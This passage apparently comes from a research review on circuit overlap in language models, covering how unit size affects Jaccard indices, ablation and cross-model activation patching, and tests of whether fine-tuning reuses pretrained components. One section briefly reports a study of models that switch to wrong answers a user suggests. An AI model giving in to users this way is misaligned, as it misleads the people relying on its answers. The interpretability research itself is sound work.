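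As a second control, they ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which fails almost all the reasoning tasks. The domains were only weakly separated, and most of that separation came from language, the one domain the model handles well. The datasets alone therefore don't produce the full pattern. However, GPT-2 small is hundreds of times smaller than the other models and may also represent the meaning of the prompts less well, so this control can't fully separate meaning from reasoning.

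### How unit size reconciles the results

Both papers find that unrelated tasks share few important neurons and that closely related tasks share more. The papers seem to disagree because one reports that unrelated tasks share most of their important components, while the other reports that such tasks share almost no important neurons.

The same model can show high overlap between blocks and almost none between neurons. Qwen3-4B has 36 MLP blocks with 9,728 neurons each. Suppose addition and science questions each depend on 350 neurons, about 0.1% of the total, and both sets are scattered at random over the blocks. An average block then contains about ten neurons for each task. Practically every block matters for both tasks, so the Jaccard index for blocks is about 1, while the expected index for neurons is 0.0005. Even if each task depended on only 36 neurons, about 64% of the blocks would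 contain at least one neuron for a given task, and the expected Jaccard index for blocks would be about 0.47.

A shared MLP block is weak evidence that two tasks use the same mechanism, because a block is large and the tasks may use different parts of it. A shared attention head is somewhat better evidence because a head is much smaller, and researchers can check what it attends to and what it copies.

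Larger sets of neurons are also less specific. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, the overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5% (14.1% compared with 10.2%). In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the specificity gap for neurons fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when the researchers kept the top 30% for each example instead of the top 10%.

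Neurons have the opposite weakness, because few of them matter on every example of a task. Sparse autoencoder features have the same problem, as the names task in Gemma 2 2B shows. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half the examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's most important features reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. The researchers conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples.

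If addition and clock questions use the same template, they could share most of their recurring features without sharing the step that produces the answer. The developer can detect this by removing the recurring units and checking whether the model gets worse at the task. On other measures, features behaved much like neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the average specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, although the feature circuits contained about a tenth as many units.

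Unit size may not fully explain the results, because the models also differed in size. The component results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters, while the 46-task comparison used much larger models but did not measure components. Larger models have more heads and may specialise them more. A shared neuron is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a shared block is, but it is not proof, because even a neuron can do different things on two tasks.

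### How high an overlap can be

Two measurements of the same task rarely have an overlap close to 1, so an overlap of 0.2 or 0.4 is not necessarily low. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for each task. Their average Jaccard index was 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. For components, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did, since EAP-IG found an overlap of 0.56 between different tasks.

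The component circuits found with RelP also mattered less than those found with EAP-IG. Removing a RelP circuit reduced accuracy by 11% of baseline more than removing a random set did, compared with 56% for EAP-IG. This favours EAP-IG, although the shortage of MLP blocks for its random control sets may have inflated the 56% figure.

Pairs of nearly identical tasks are another rough guide to how high overlap can get in practice. The easy and hard science questions come from the same benchmark and have the same format, yet their neuron circuits overlapped by only 0.35 to 0.56, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for their component circuits. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had a Jaccard index of 0.43. Those circuits consisted of connections between components, which are a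 finer unit than the components themselves.

As with activation overlap, the developer can estimate a ceiling for the task at hand by comparing two halves of the addition prompts. Comparing "27 + 45 =" with "twenty-seven plus forty-five equals" gives a second, probably lower, ceiling that also reflects changes in wording. The measured overlap can then be placed between chance and the ceiling:

relative overlap = (measured − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

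Suppose the top 1% of neurons for addition and the top 1% for clock times have a Jaccard index of 0.20. Chance is 0.005, and two halves of the addition prompts give 0.40. Subtracting chance from both indices gives a relative overlap of 0.195/0.395 = 0.49. The two tasks therefore overlap about half as much as two samples of the same task, even though an index of 0.20 looks low by itself.

### Shared computation with little overlap

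Two circuits may also do similar work while sharing few units. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* compares five tasks about the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement, with five about reasoning, facts or keeping track of a situation. For each task, the researchers kept just enough of the most important connections for the circuit alone to recover 85% of the model's performance.

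The median Jaccard index was 0.15 between two form tasks and 0.11 between a form task and one of the others. Both figures are far above chance, because the circuits contained only a few percent of the model's connections, but they are close to each other. Removing the backbone that all the circuits shared lowered the overall median only from 0.11 to 0.10.

The researchers then measured cross-task faithfulness, the share of another task's performance that a circuit recovers when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. The median was 0.11 between two form tasks and 0.14 between two tasks from the other group, but only 0.01 and 0.05 for pairs with one task from each group.

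A circuit that recovers 11% of another task's performance does not contain everything that task needs. Still, when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five form tasks fell into one cluster, which had not happened when they grouped tasks by overlap. The separation was clearer when they repeated the analysis with components and with neurons.

The measures can disagree because the Jaccard index counts every connection equally, while performance depends mostly on the strongest ones. Suppose two circuits each have 100 connections and share only the ten strongest. Their Jaccard index is 10/190, or about 0.05, yet each circuit might perform the other's task fairly well.

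Merullo and colleagues also found that the names and colours tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 XL, four of the top ten heads for the names task also acted as mover heads on the colours task, without being among its top ten. As models grow, more heads can do the same job, so short lists of the most important heads for each task are less likely to overlap.

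### Moving activations between tasks

A more direct test is to take activations from one task and insert them into another. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, did this with tasks that involve counting one or two steps forwards or backwards through a cycle, such as the weekdays, the months or the positions on a clock. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could do seven of the nine tasks well enough to study. For each task, the researchers searched one layer for a small set of neurons that could recover at least 80% of that layer's contribution to the answer. The median Jaccard index between two tasks' sets was only 0.122.

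Suppose the model is working out which month comes two months after March. The researchers set the neurons selected for weekdays to zero, which makes the right answer less likely. They then gave those neurons the activations they had when the model worked out which day comes two days after Wednesday. To measure the repair, they used the margin, the logit difference between the right answer and the best wrong one:

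restoration = (margin after inserting − margin after zeroing) / (original margin − margin after zeroing)

If the margin was 5 originally, 2 after zeroing and 4 after inserting, the restoration is 2/3. Restoration was 0.651 higher with activations from a problem with the same number and direction of steps than with activations from a problem with a different step. This suggests that the neurons carry information about the step in a form that other tasks can use.

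The other two controls support a more cautious reading. One kept the step but shifted the starting position by half a cycle, and the other used random neurons. Compared with the average of all three controls, the matching activations restored only 0.252 more. Since one of the three differences was 0.651, the other two must average about 0.05, so the matching activations were hardly better than these two controls. Much of the 0.651 may therefore reflect harm from inserting the wrong step. That harm is still evidence of a shared code, because a wrong step from the weekday task should not matter much if the month task ignores it, but it does not show that one circuit can replace another.

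The method also makes the low overlap less surprising. Desai and Pendharkar excluded examples on which zeroing the neurons had almost no effect, so the remaining examples all depended on neurons selected for a different task. Their search kept only the smallest sufficient set and could leave out other neurons that the task used, so two sets can differ even if the tasks rely on many of the same neurons. Almost all the evidence comes from this one model, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct provided only ten usable comparisons.

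Feucht and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out ordinary base-10 addition for several cyclic tasks. If a developer's model handles clock times in the same way, addition and clock times may share neurons, with the wrap-around happening elsewhere.

### When two tasks have the same answers

A circuit can also appear to perform another task because the two tasks often have the same output. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) studied a small model trained to edit strings of symbols in ten ways. They report that circuits for similar operations shared many neurons and could perform each other's tasks. For example, the circuits for repeating a string, writing its last symbol twice, and swapping its first and last symbols were all good at plain copying.

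We would expect this if copying is a step in all three operations. But copying a string and copying it with the last symbol written twice give outputs that differ only at the end. If a score averages over the whole string, a circuit that only copies will score well on both. Mondorf and colleagues therefore also scored the circuits at only the positions where the correct outputs differ.

The developer faces the same problem, because addition and clock questions have the same answer when the sum is twelve or less. For example, two hours after 9 o'clock is 11 o'clock, and 9 + 2 is 11. An addition circuit could answer those questions without any part that handles the wrap-around. Testing the circuit separately on questions that pass twelve would show whether it can do the whole task or only the part that is ordinary addition.

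### Checks to run

Before concluding that important units shared by addition and clock times amount to a shared mechanism, the developer can run these checks:

1. **Remove random sets of the same size.** Each set should have the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the shared units. Several sets are better than one, because the damage can vary a lot between them. If the shared units include so many blocks that no matching set exists, the developer should use a stricter cutoff.

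2. **Add an unrelated task.** Subject-verb agreement is a good choice because it involves no arithmetic. If it shares as many important units with addition as clock times do, the overlap says nothing specific about adding. A second control with the same template and numbers, such as choosing the larger number, helps to rule out shared formatting.

3. **Remove shared and exclusive units separately.** Suppose removing the shared units costs 60 points on addition, 55 on clock times and 58 on subject-verb agreement. These units are probably general-purpose. If the loss on agreement is only 4 points, they are more likely to be doing something that the two arithmetic tasks have in common. The units exclusive to clock times should then matter most on questions that pass twelve.

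4. **Look inside the shared components.** If both tasks need the same MLP block, the developer should rank its neurons for each task and compare the two lists. For a shared head, it helps to check which tokens it attends to and what it copies from them.

5. **Use a second attribution method.** Running both EAP-IG and RelP on both tasks shows whether the overlap depends on the method. Where they disagree about a unit, exact patching can settle whether it matters.

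6. **Insert activations from one task into the other.** The developer can take the shared units' activations from "9 + 5 =" and insert them while the model answers "9 o'clock + 3 hours =". If the units carry the amount to be added in the same form on both tasks, the answer should shift from 12 o'clock towards 2 o'clock. Activations from "9 + 3 =" should leave it at 12. A shift towards 2 would be much stronger evidence than a high overlap, because it would show that both tasks use the contents of these units in the same way.

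## Testing whether fine-tuning reused a component

An overlap score computed before fine-tuning predicts reuse, so testing it requires measuring reuse afterwards. Suppose the developer has trained the model on clock times and it now answers questions about them well. There are four main ways to check whether it does so using units that already did addition. From weakest to strongest, the developer can compare the circuits found before and after training, remove the pretrained circuit from the fine-tuned model, move activations between the two models, or restrict which units the training can change.

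### Comparing circuits before and after

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits for entity tracking. In this task, the prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, and the model has to name what one of them contains. Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, were right 82% of the time.

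Path patching identified a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B. The researchers then ran the fine-tuned models with every other head's output replaced by its average and the MLP blocks unchanged. Goat-7B still scored 73% and FLoat-7B 72%, nearly nine-tenths of their full accuracy, while random circuits of the same size scored about 1%. The heads also kept the same roles in every model. Some passed on the position of the right object in the list, and later heads used that position to fetch the object.

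A new search in each fine-tuned model found 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72. Random sets of these sizes would share about four. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened the existing mechanism and added heads to it, but the evidence for added heads is weaker. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff, so the researchers chose to keep 90 heads for Llama-7B and 200 for each fine-tuned model before pruning. Goat-7B's 175-head circuit scored 77% when they ran it in the original Llama-7B, compared with 66% for the full Llama-7B, so many of the extra heads may have been able to help before fine-tuning.

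Differences in circuit size also distort the Jaccard index, which is only 54/193 = 0.28 here even though three-quarters of the original heads remained in the circuit. Training can shrink circuits too. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that the same search found circuits about half as large after ordinary LoRA (low-rank adaptation, which trains small matrices added to the frozen weights). The share of the pretrained circuit that remains is easier to interpret than the index, as long as the developer compares it with chance.

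A comparison of two training methods shows why chance matters. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. They first used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct answers. They then trained the resulting model with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own answers are right. To find each model's circuit, they trained a mask that selects attention heads.

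| Model | Heads in circuit | Share of all heads | Share of base circuit retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 297 | 51.6% | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | about 265 | 46.0% | about 52% |
| After reinforcement learning | about 296 | 51.4% | about 68% |

A circuit made of a random 46% of all heads would contain about 46% of the base circuit's heads. Supervised fine-tuning therefore kept only about 6 percentage points more than chance, and reinforcement learning about 17 points more. Since reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, it apparently brought back heads that supervised training had dropped. The mask search may also select different heads each time, and repeating it on the base model would show how much the selection varies.

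Rojas Nunez and colleagues also tested whether training changed the most important heads in particular. They correlated each head's necessity, the drop in the right answer's log-probability when they disrupted the head, with the change in its mask value. The correlation was −0.125 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.022 after reinforcement learning. The lack of a positive link is not evidence against reuse, because a head that belongs fully to the circuit both before and after training has a change of about zero, however much the new skill depends on it.

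Fine-tuning can also change how the same heads are connected. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose mathematical tasks that the base model did badly. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, full fine-tuning raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 18% to 79%. They used EAP-IG to find the top 5% of connections at successive checkpoints and found that connections changed two to three times as much as components did. They argue that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by changing connections, and that earlier studies missed this because they chose tasks the model could already do.

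Part of that difference probably comes from how they count. A component can stay in the circuit while many of its connections change. Their rate also adds up the changes between successive checkpoints, so a connection that drops out and later returns counts twice, even though the final circuit is the same. Comparing only the first and last circuits would avoid this double counting.

Wang and colleagues also found circuits that reproduced most of the pretrained model's behaviour on tasks it usually got wrong. Their measure compares the circuit with the whole model, not with the right answers. If a model cannot work out clock times, its "clock circuit" may reproduce its mistakes, and finding the same circuit after training would be weak evidence of how the model learned the skill.

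### Removing the pretrained circuit

A more direct test is to remove the pretrained addition circuit from the fine-tuned model and see whether performance on clock times drops. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used a similar intervention on models that switch from a correct multiple-choice answer to a wrong one when the user suggests it. They trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained such suggestions. In chat format, the model then switched to suggested wrong answers at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples.

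Resetting eight attention heads to their values on the prompt without the hint reversed 54 to 73% of the changed answers. Resetting random heads reversed at most 3%. The new behaviour therefore depended largely on those eight heads. But the researchers had selected these heads in Meta's chat version of the model, and a strict test of reuse would require selecting them in the base model before training.

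A small loss after removal does not rule out reuse, because other heads may compensate. When Prakash and colleagues removed all 68 heads that fetch the object in Goat-7B, accuracy fell from 82% to 41%, still far above guessing. A circuit can also become less necessary during training even when no other task is involved. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* followed the names task through the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B, searching for the circuit again at each checkpoint. The circuit's necessity was 50 to 70% for most of training but only 9 to 13% after the final stage.

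The developer should therefore also remove the fine-tuned model's own clock circuit. If that also does little damage, a small loss from removing the addition circuit is uninformative. A large loss from removing the addition circuit is evidence of reuse only if removing random sets of components of the same size does less damage and the model can still do an unrelated task without the addition circuit.

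It is best to choose the ablation method before seeing the results. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared heads linked to reasoning with heads from the base model. Under one ablation method, removing either set lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. The researchers then used zero ablation because the first method barely separated the two sets. That choice may be reasonable, but a separation that appears under only one method is weaker evidence than one that appears under both.

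### Moving activations between the two models

In cross-model activation patching, which Prakash and colleagues introduced, the researcher runs both models on the same prompt and copies a unit's activation from one into the other. Copying from the fine-tuned model into the base model tests whether the unit carries the improvement. For a set of units S and a performance measure L,

recovery(S) = (L(base with S patched) − L(base)) / (L(fine-tuned) − L(base))

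If the base model gets 20% of clock questions right, the fine-tuned model 90%, and the base model with patched addition units 62%, then patching recovers 42 of the 70 percentage points gained by fine-tuning, or 0.6 of the improvement.

Prakash and colleagues patched activations from fine-tuned models into the base model, Llama-7B. Patching the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, and patching the heads that pass on the object's position also helped substantially. The base model could use these activations directly, which suggests that fine-tuning preserved how these heads represent information.

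In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) applied the method to small Pythia models trained on specialised question sets. For general knowledge and biomedical questions, five heads or MLP blocks recovered more than 90% of the improvement in how likely the model was to write the right answer.

High recovery shows that the improvement passes through a unit, but training may have changed something earlier in the model. Patching the whole output of the final layer, for example, would recover nearly everything, whatever training had changed. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore distinguishes the place where information takes effect from the weights that produce it. When Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for the important heads into the aligned model, the aligned model's tendency to give in to hints barely changed. The behaviour passed through those heads, but the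 copied weights did not account for the difference between the two models.

The developer also cannot add up the recoveries for single units. Asiaee gives the example of a unit u that affects the output only through a later unit v. If patching either one recovers the whole improvement, the two recoveries add up to 200%, while patching both together recovers 100%. The developer should therefore patch all the addition units at once.

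Patching too little of an activation can make the test fail. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that patching only the activation's interpretable "Fourier-plane" coordinates raised the base model's accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching a small number of directions in which the base and fine-tuned models differed raised it to 73.0%. Because those directions were derived from the difference between the models, they show where the improvement lies but not whether fine-tuning reused a component the base model already had.

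The opposite error is also possible. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) notes that patching can give a model activations it would never normally produce, or activate pathways that are otherwise inactive.

Patching in both directions, with random controls, makes the test stronger. Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made hints more effective. When they swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers, each model's response to hints moved 61 to 73% of the way to the other's. But in one model family, swapping some random sets of layers moved it 63 to 74% of the way, and those sets happened to include a layer with an important head. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each family, excluding the layers known to matter, and all of them moved the response less than 30% of the way. The six layers therefore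 have a real effect, but swapping other layers can also work.

### Restricting what training can change

The developer can also fine-tune two copies of the model, updating only the addition units in one and everything except those units in the other. Each copy needs a control with the same number of trainable parameters in randomly chosen units.

The choice of which units to train can affect how well a model learns. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, ranked the attention heads of Qwen3-4B by the size of the training gradient and trained only half of them on mathematics. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.9% with the top half, 53.3% with a random half and 50.8% with the bottom half. Kialy and Ben-Artzi (2026), in *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, found a larger difference in an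 image classifier, where training the parts selected by EAP-IG gave 90.4% accuracy and training random parts gave 79.8%. They do not claim that the selected parts explain how the model works. Some units may be easier to train for any purpose, and Shi and colleagues found that heads ranked similarly across tasks.

Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) tested reuse more closely in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*. They identified about 63 of the 512 attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the circuit it uses to judge whether an Indonesian text is positive or negative. Removing this circuit lowered accuracy on Indonesian by 53%, while removing random heads outside it lowered accuracy by 14%. They then trained the model on 25 to 100 examples in each of four related languages, such as Javanese, changing only selected heads and the normalisation layers.

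| What they trained | New languages | Indonesian | Emotion task | Topic task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.8% | 73.5% | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Circuit heads | 54.4% | 69.5% | 40.2% | 69.3% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 53.6% | 70.3% | 36.1% | 64.3% |
| Heads with almost no relevance | 50.5% | 65.5% | 39.4% | 58.7% |
| The whole model | 55.3% | 62.4% | 6.1% | 12.2% |

Training random heads outside the circuit worked almost as well as training the circuit. In a larger, 3-billion-parameter model, both reached 58.7%. Nur'aini and colleagues interpret this as recruitment, meaning that training adapted other heads to the new languages instead of editing the existing mechanism. Training the circuit better preserved performance on the emotion and topic tasks in the smaller model, but training random heads did slightly better on the topic task in the larger one.

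These results do not show that the recruited heads replaced the circuit. Frozen heads still run, so the trained heads might convert Javanese text into a form that the Indonesian circuit can already handle, which would reuse the circuit without changing it. Similarly, if the developer freezes the addition units and the model still learns clock times, it may have formed separate units or learned to send clock questions through the frozen ones. Ablating the frozen units after training would distinguish the two. Restricting training is the strongest test of what learning needs to change, but testing what the finished model uses also requires ablation.

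### A fair contest between the two overlaps

To find out which overlap predicts reuse better, the developer needs many pairs of tasks. Each pair consists of a source task that the base model can do, such as addition, and a target task that it will learn, such as clock times. A fair comparison could go as follows:

1. Choose targets that the base model does poorly but better than chance, so that both overlaps are measurable.
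2. Compute both overlaps on the base model, using the same units, prompts and token positions and the same number of units per task. Record the scores before any training.
3. Measure how similar the source and target prompts are as plain text, for example by their shared vocabulary and the similarity of their sentence embeddings.
4. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each target, several times with different random seeds.
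5. For every pair, remove the source's pretrained circuit from the fine-tuned model. The reuse score is the accuracy lost on the target, minus the loss from removing a matched random set.
6. Rank the pairs by reuse and compute the rank correlation with each overlap.

If the developer measures one overlap over neurons and the other over heads, the contest would partly compare unit sizes. Step 5 can also favour causal overlap if the same attribution method selects the units for both the prediction and the outcome, because any errors in that method would then make the two agree. The developer can reduce this advantage by selecting the circuits in step 5 with a different method and fresh prompts, and by repeating the contest with recovery from cross-model patching as the outcome.

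Both kinds of overlap may be limited in how well they predict whether fine-tuning will reuse a component. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) compared circuits estimated before fine-tuning with the circuits of a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B and found that the earlier estimates missed changes that training made.

Text similarity could produce a correlation by itself, since similar prompts activate similar units and may also lead to more reuse. A partial correlation removes the part that text similarity can explain. If r(o,u) is the correlation between overlap and reuse, and t stands for text similarity,

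partial r = (r(o,u) − r(o,t) × r(u,t)) / √((1 − r(o,t)²)(1 − r(u,t)²))

Suppose activation overlap and causal overlap each correlate with reuse at 0.6, and text similarity correlates with reuse at 0.7. If text similarity also correlates with activation overlap at 0.8 but with causal overlap at only 0.3, then controlling for text similarity lowers activation overlap's correlation with reuse to 0.09 and causal overlap's to 0.57. Activation overlap therefore adds almost nothing to what text similarity predicts.

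Pairs that share a task are not independent. With ten sources and five targets there are 50 pairs, but each source appears in five of them and each target in ten. One source with an unusual prompt format could shift five results. In larger comparisons, the number of pairs can greatly overstate the amount of independent evidence. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compares 200 circuits, which gives 19,900 pairs, and each circuit appears in 199 of them.

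A permutation test can account for this structure by shuffling task labels instead of individual pairs. The developer arranges the reuse scores in a grid, with a row for each source and a column for each target. They shuffle whole rows and whole columns, recompute the correlation between reuse and overlap, and repeat 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose correlation is at least as high as the real one.

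This tests whether an overlap predicts reuse at all. To test which overlap predicts it better, the developer can resample whole tasks, or leave out one task at a time along with every pair that includes it, and check whether the difference between the two correlations keeps the same sign.

### A worked example with six sources

The ranks in this example are invented. The target is clock times, and rank 1 means the most reuse or the highest overlap.

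| Source task | Reuse | Activation overlap | Causal overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding days to a weekday | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Addition | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Subtraction | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Comparing two numbers | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Counting letters | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Naming capitals | 6 | 5 | 6 |

With n tasks and a difference d between a task's two ranks, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For activation overlap, all six ranks are off by one, so Σd² = 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. For causal overlap, only two ranks are off, each by one, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94.

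Both correlations are higher than chance would usually produce. Of the 720 possible orders of six tasks, 21 (2.9%) would match the reuse ranking at least as well as activation overlap does, and 6 (0.8%) at least as well as causal overlap does. But causal overlap's higher correlation is no reason to prefer it. Suppose the reuse scores for weekdays and addition were 41 and 40 points, and another training run reversed them. The reuse ranks would become 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, and both correlations would be 0.89. If subtraction and comparing numbers also swapped ranks, the correlation would be 0.94 for activation overlap and 0.77 for causal overlap.

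Comparing the ranks task by task does not show which overlap is better either. Causal overlap is closer to the reuse rank for four tasks, and the two overlaps are equally close for the other two. If neither overlap were better and the four results were independent, all four would favour the same overlap one time in eight by chance. The results are also not independent, because moving one task in a ranking moves another.

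As a rough guide, if the true correlations were 0.83 and 0.94 and the developer measured each on its own set of independent tasks, the developer would need about 50 tasks per set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same tasks for both overlaps may reduce that number, but it would rise if the correlations were weaker and closer together. Adding more sources would not show whether the result holds for other skills, because every pair in this example has clock times as its target.

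## Which overlap predicts reuse: the experiments so far

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured both overlaps on the same pairs of tasks and checked which better predicted the result of fine-tuning. The available evidence is indirect, because none of the existing studies measures reuse itself. Some relate activation overlap to transfer without changing the model's weights. Others relate causal overlap, or a similar measure, to how much fine-tuning damages other skills or to how well a model handles a new format.

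### Activation overlap and borrowed prompts

*Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt in computer vision to predict transfer from a network's internals. It compared 20 networks, each trained for a different visual task, such as estimating depth or classifying objects. For each network, the researchers used about 1,000 unlabelled images to compute attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the network's internal representation. They treated networks with similar maps as related. The results closely resembled those of Taskonomy, an earlier project that had measured transfer by training a model for every pair of tasks. Comparing maps took about 20 GPU-hours, while Taskonomy had taken thousands. Because attribution maps measure the importance of pixels rather than of units inside the network, this method is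 only a precursor to measuring causal overlap.

Su and colleagues tested whether activation overlap predicts how well a soft prompt trained for one task works on another. They trained a prompt for each of 17 tasks and then used each prompt, unchanged, on the other tasks. For every target task, they ranked the other tasks' prompts twice, once by activation overlap with the target's own prompt and once by how well they worked on the target. The average Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.497 for RoBERTa-large (330 million parameters) and 0.369 for T5-XXL (11 billion). The best rival measure, an average cosine similarity between the prompts' own vectors, reached 0.447 and 0.335, so activation overlap was only slightly better.

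Much of this correlation could come from recognising what type of task a prompt is for. Prompts generally worked well on tasks of the same type, such as two kinds of sentiment analysis, and often no better than random prompts on tasks of other types. Imagine a measure that ranks the sources of the target's own type first and guesses the rest of the order. If the target has n possible sources, k of them are of its type, and those k really do transfer best, the expected correlation is

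ρ = 3k(n − k) / (n² − 1)

RoBERTa-large could perform 13 of the 17 tasks, so each target has 12 possible sources. For a sentiment task, five of the sources are also sentiment tasks, and the formula gives 0.73. For a task from a type with only two tasks, it gives 0.23. The average over all 13 targets is 0.51, and the same calculation for the 17 tasks on T5-XXL gives 0.37. Both averages almost exactly match the correlations that Su and colleagues found. Same-type prompts did not always transfer best, so a measure based only on task type would actually score somewhat lower, but neuron overlap may still have given them little information beyond the task labels.

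Su and colleagues suspect that overlap works less well in larger models because these have more redundant neurons, so two prompts can activate different neurons that have the same function. Within the T5 family, the correlation did fall with model size. On T5-XXL, it rose from 0.369 to 0.463 when they counted only neurons that were active under all three prompts trained for a task from different random starts. That is above the 0.37 expected from task type, so the filtered overlap probably carries some information beyond task type.

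This kind of transfer can help training. Su and colleagues also trained new prompts starting from the prompt that had worked best on the target task. On one set of ethical judgements, T5-XXL then reached 95.3% accuracy instead of 87.0%, in about a thirtieth of the training steps. On another, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 90.7%. They chose the starting prompts by measured performance, not by overlap. Computing the overlap would not have saved work, because it requires a trained prompt for the target task, which a developer who wants a forecast before training on clock times does not have.

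### Skill neurons

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, improved the measure by leaving out most neurons and keeping only "skill neurons", whose activations predict the correct label for an input.

For a task with two labels, such as deciding whether a review is positive, they first train a soft prompt. A neuron's baseline is its average activation at one position in the prompt over all the training examples. They then treat the neuron as a tiny classifier that answers "positive" whenever its activation exceeds the baseline, and measure its accuracy on other examples. The neuron's score is

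predictivity = max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy)

A neuron that is right 10% of the time scores 0.9, because reversing its answers would make it right 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues take each neuron's score at its best position in each prompt and average these scores over five separately trained prompts. On a set of film reviews, the best neuron in RoBERTa-base was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the whole model with its trained prompt.

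A neuron can predict the label without contributing to the model's answer, so Wang and colleagues tested whether the neurons contributed by adding random noise to their activations. Accuracy fell much more when they added noise to the most predictive neurons first than when they added it in random order. Accuracy also fell more when they added noise to neurons selected for another task of the same type than to neurons selected for a different type of task.

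They then computed the overlap of active neurons again, using only the 20% that were most predictive for the target task. Over seven tasks, the average correlation with prompt transfer rose from 0.53 to 0.71. Task type alone would give about 0.54 by the formula above, so the unrestricted overlap again looks no better than the task labels, but the restricted overlap looks better. This restriction brings the measure closer to causal overlap, since the noise test links the predictive neurons to performance. The improvement is some evidence that active neurons irrelevant to the task add noise to an overlap score.

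Neither study tests reuse under fine-tuning, because both kept the model's weights frozen and changed only the prompt. The model had to perform each new task with the neurons it already had, so reuse was guaranteed and no measure of overlap could have predicted whether it would happen.

Wang and colleagues show that the neurons were useful before any training on the task. With random, untrained prompts, the most predictive neurons classified 78.1% of the film reviews correctly, compared with 52.8% in a model with random weights. Adding noise to the same neurons also damaged models adapted in two other ways, by training small added layers or by training only the bias terms. But both of these methods leave the neurons' weights fixed too. Ordinary fine-tuning can change those weights, so a neuron that was predictive beforehand may not keep its function.

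### Causal overlap and damage to other tasks

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the parameters of four models on six datasets. The datasets cover classifying reviews as positive or negative (Yelp and SST-2), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and CoQA), and translating English sentences into French (KDE4 and Tatoeba). They then tested the fine-tuned models on the other datasets. To measure causal overlap, they ranked the connections between components by attribution patching, kept the top 400 for each task, and counted how many of these each pair of tasks shared.

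Fine-tuning on one task generally lowered performance on tasks of a different kind, and Li and colleagues report larger drops for pairs with more overlap. When the two tasks were of the same kind, performance rose in 23 of 24 cases. The table gives some of their results as changes relative to the pretrained model, with changes between different kinds of task counted as losses.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Overlap | Change in performance |
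|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Yelp (reviews) | SST-2 (reviews) | 45% | +47% |
| GPT-2 Small | KDE4 (translation) | Tatoeba (translation) | 47% | +206% |
| GPT-2 Small | SST-2 (reviews) | KDE4 (translation) | 42% | −71% |
| GPT-2 Small | KDE4 (translation) | SST-2 (reviews) | 42% | −7% |
| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD (questions) | Yelp (reviews) | 47% | −2% |
| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD (questions) | Tatoeba (translation) | 3.5% | −88% |

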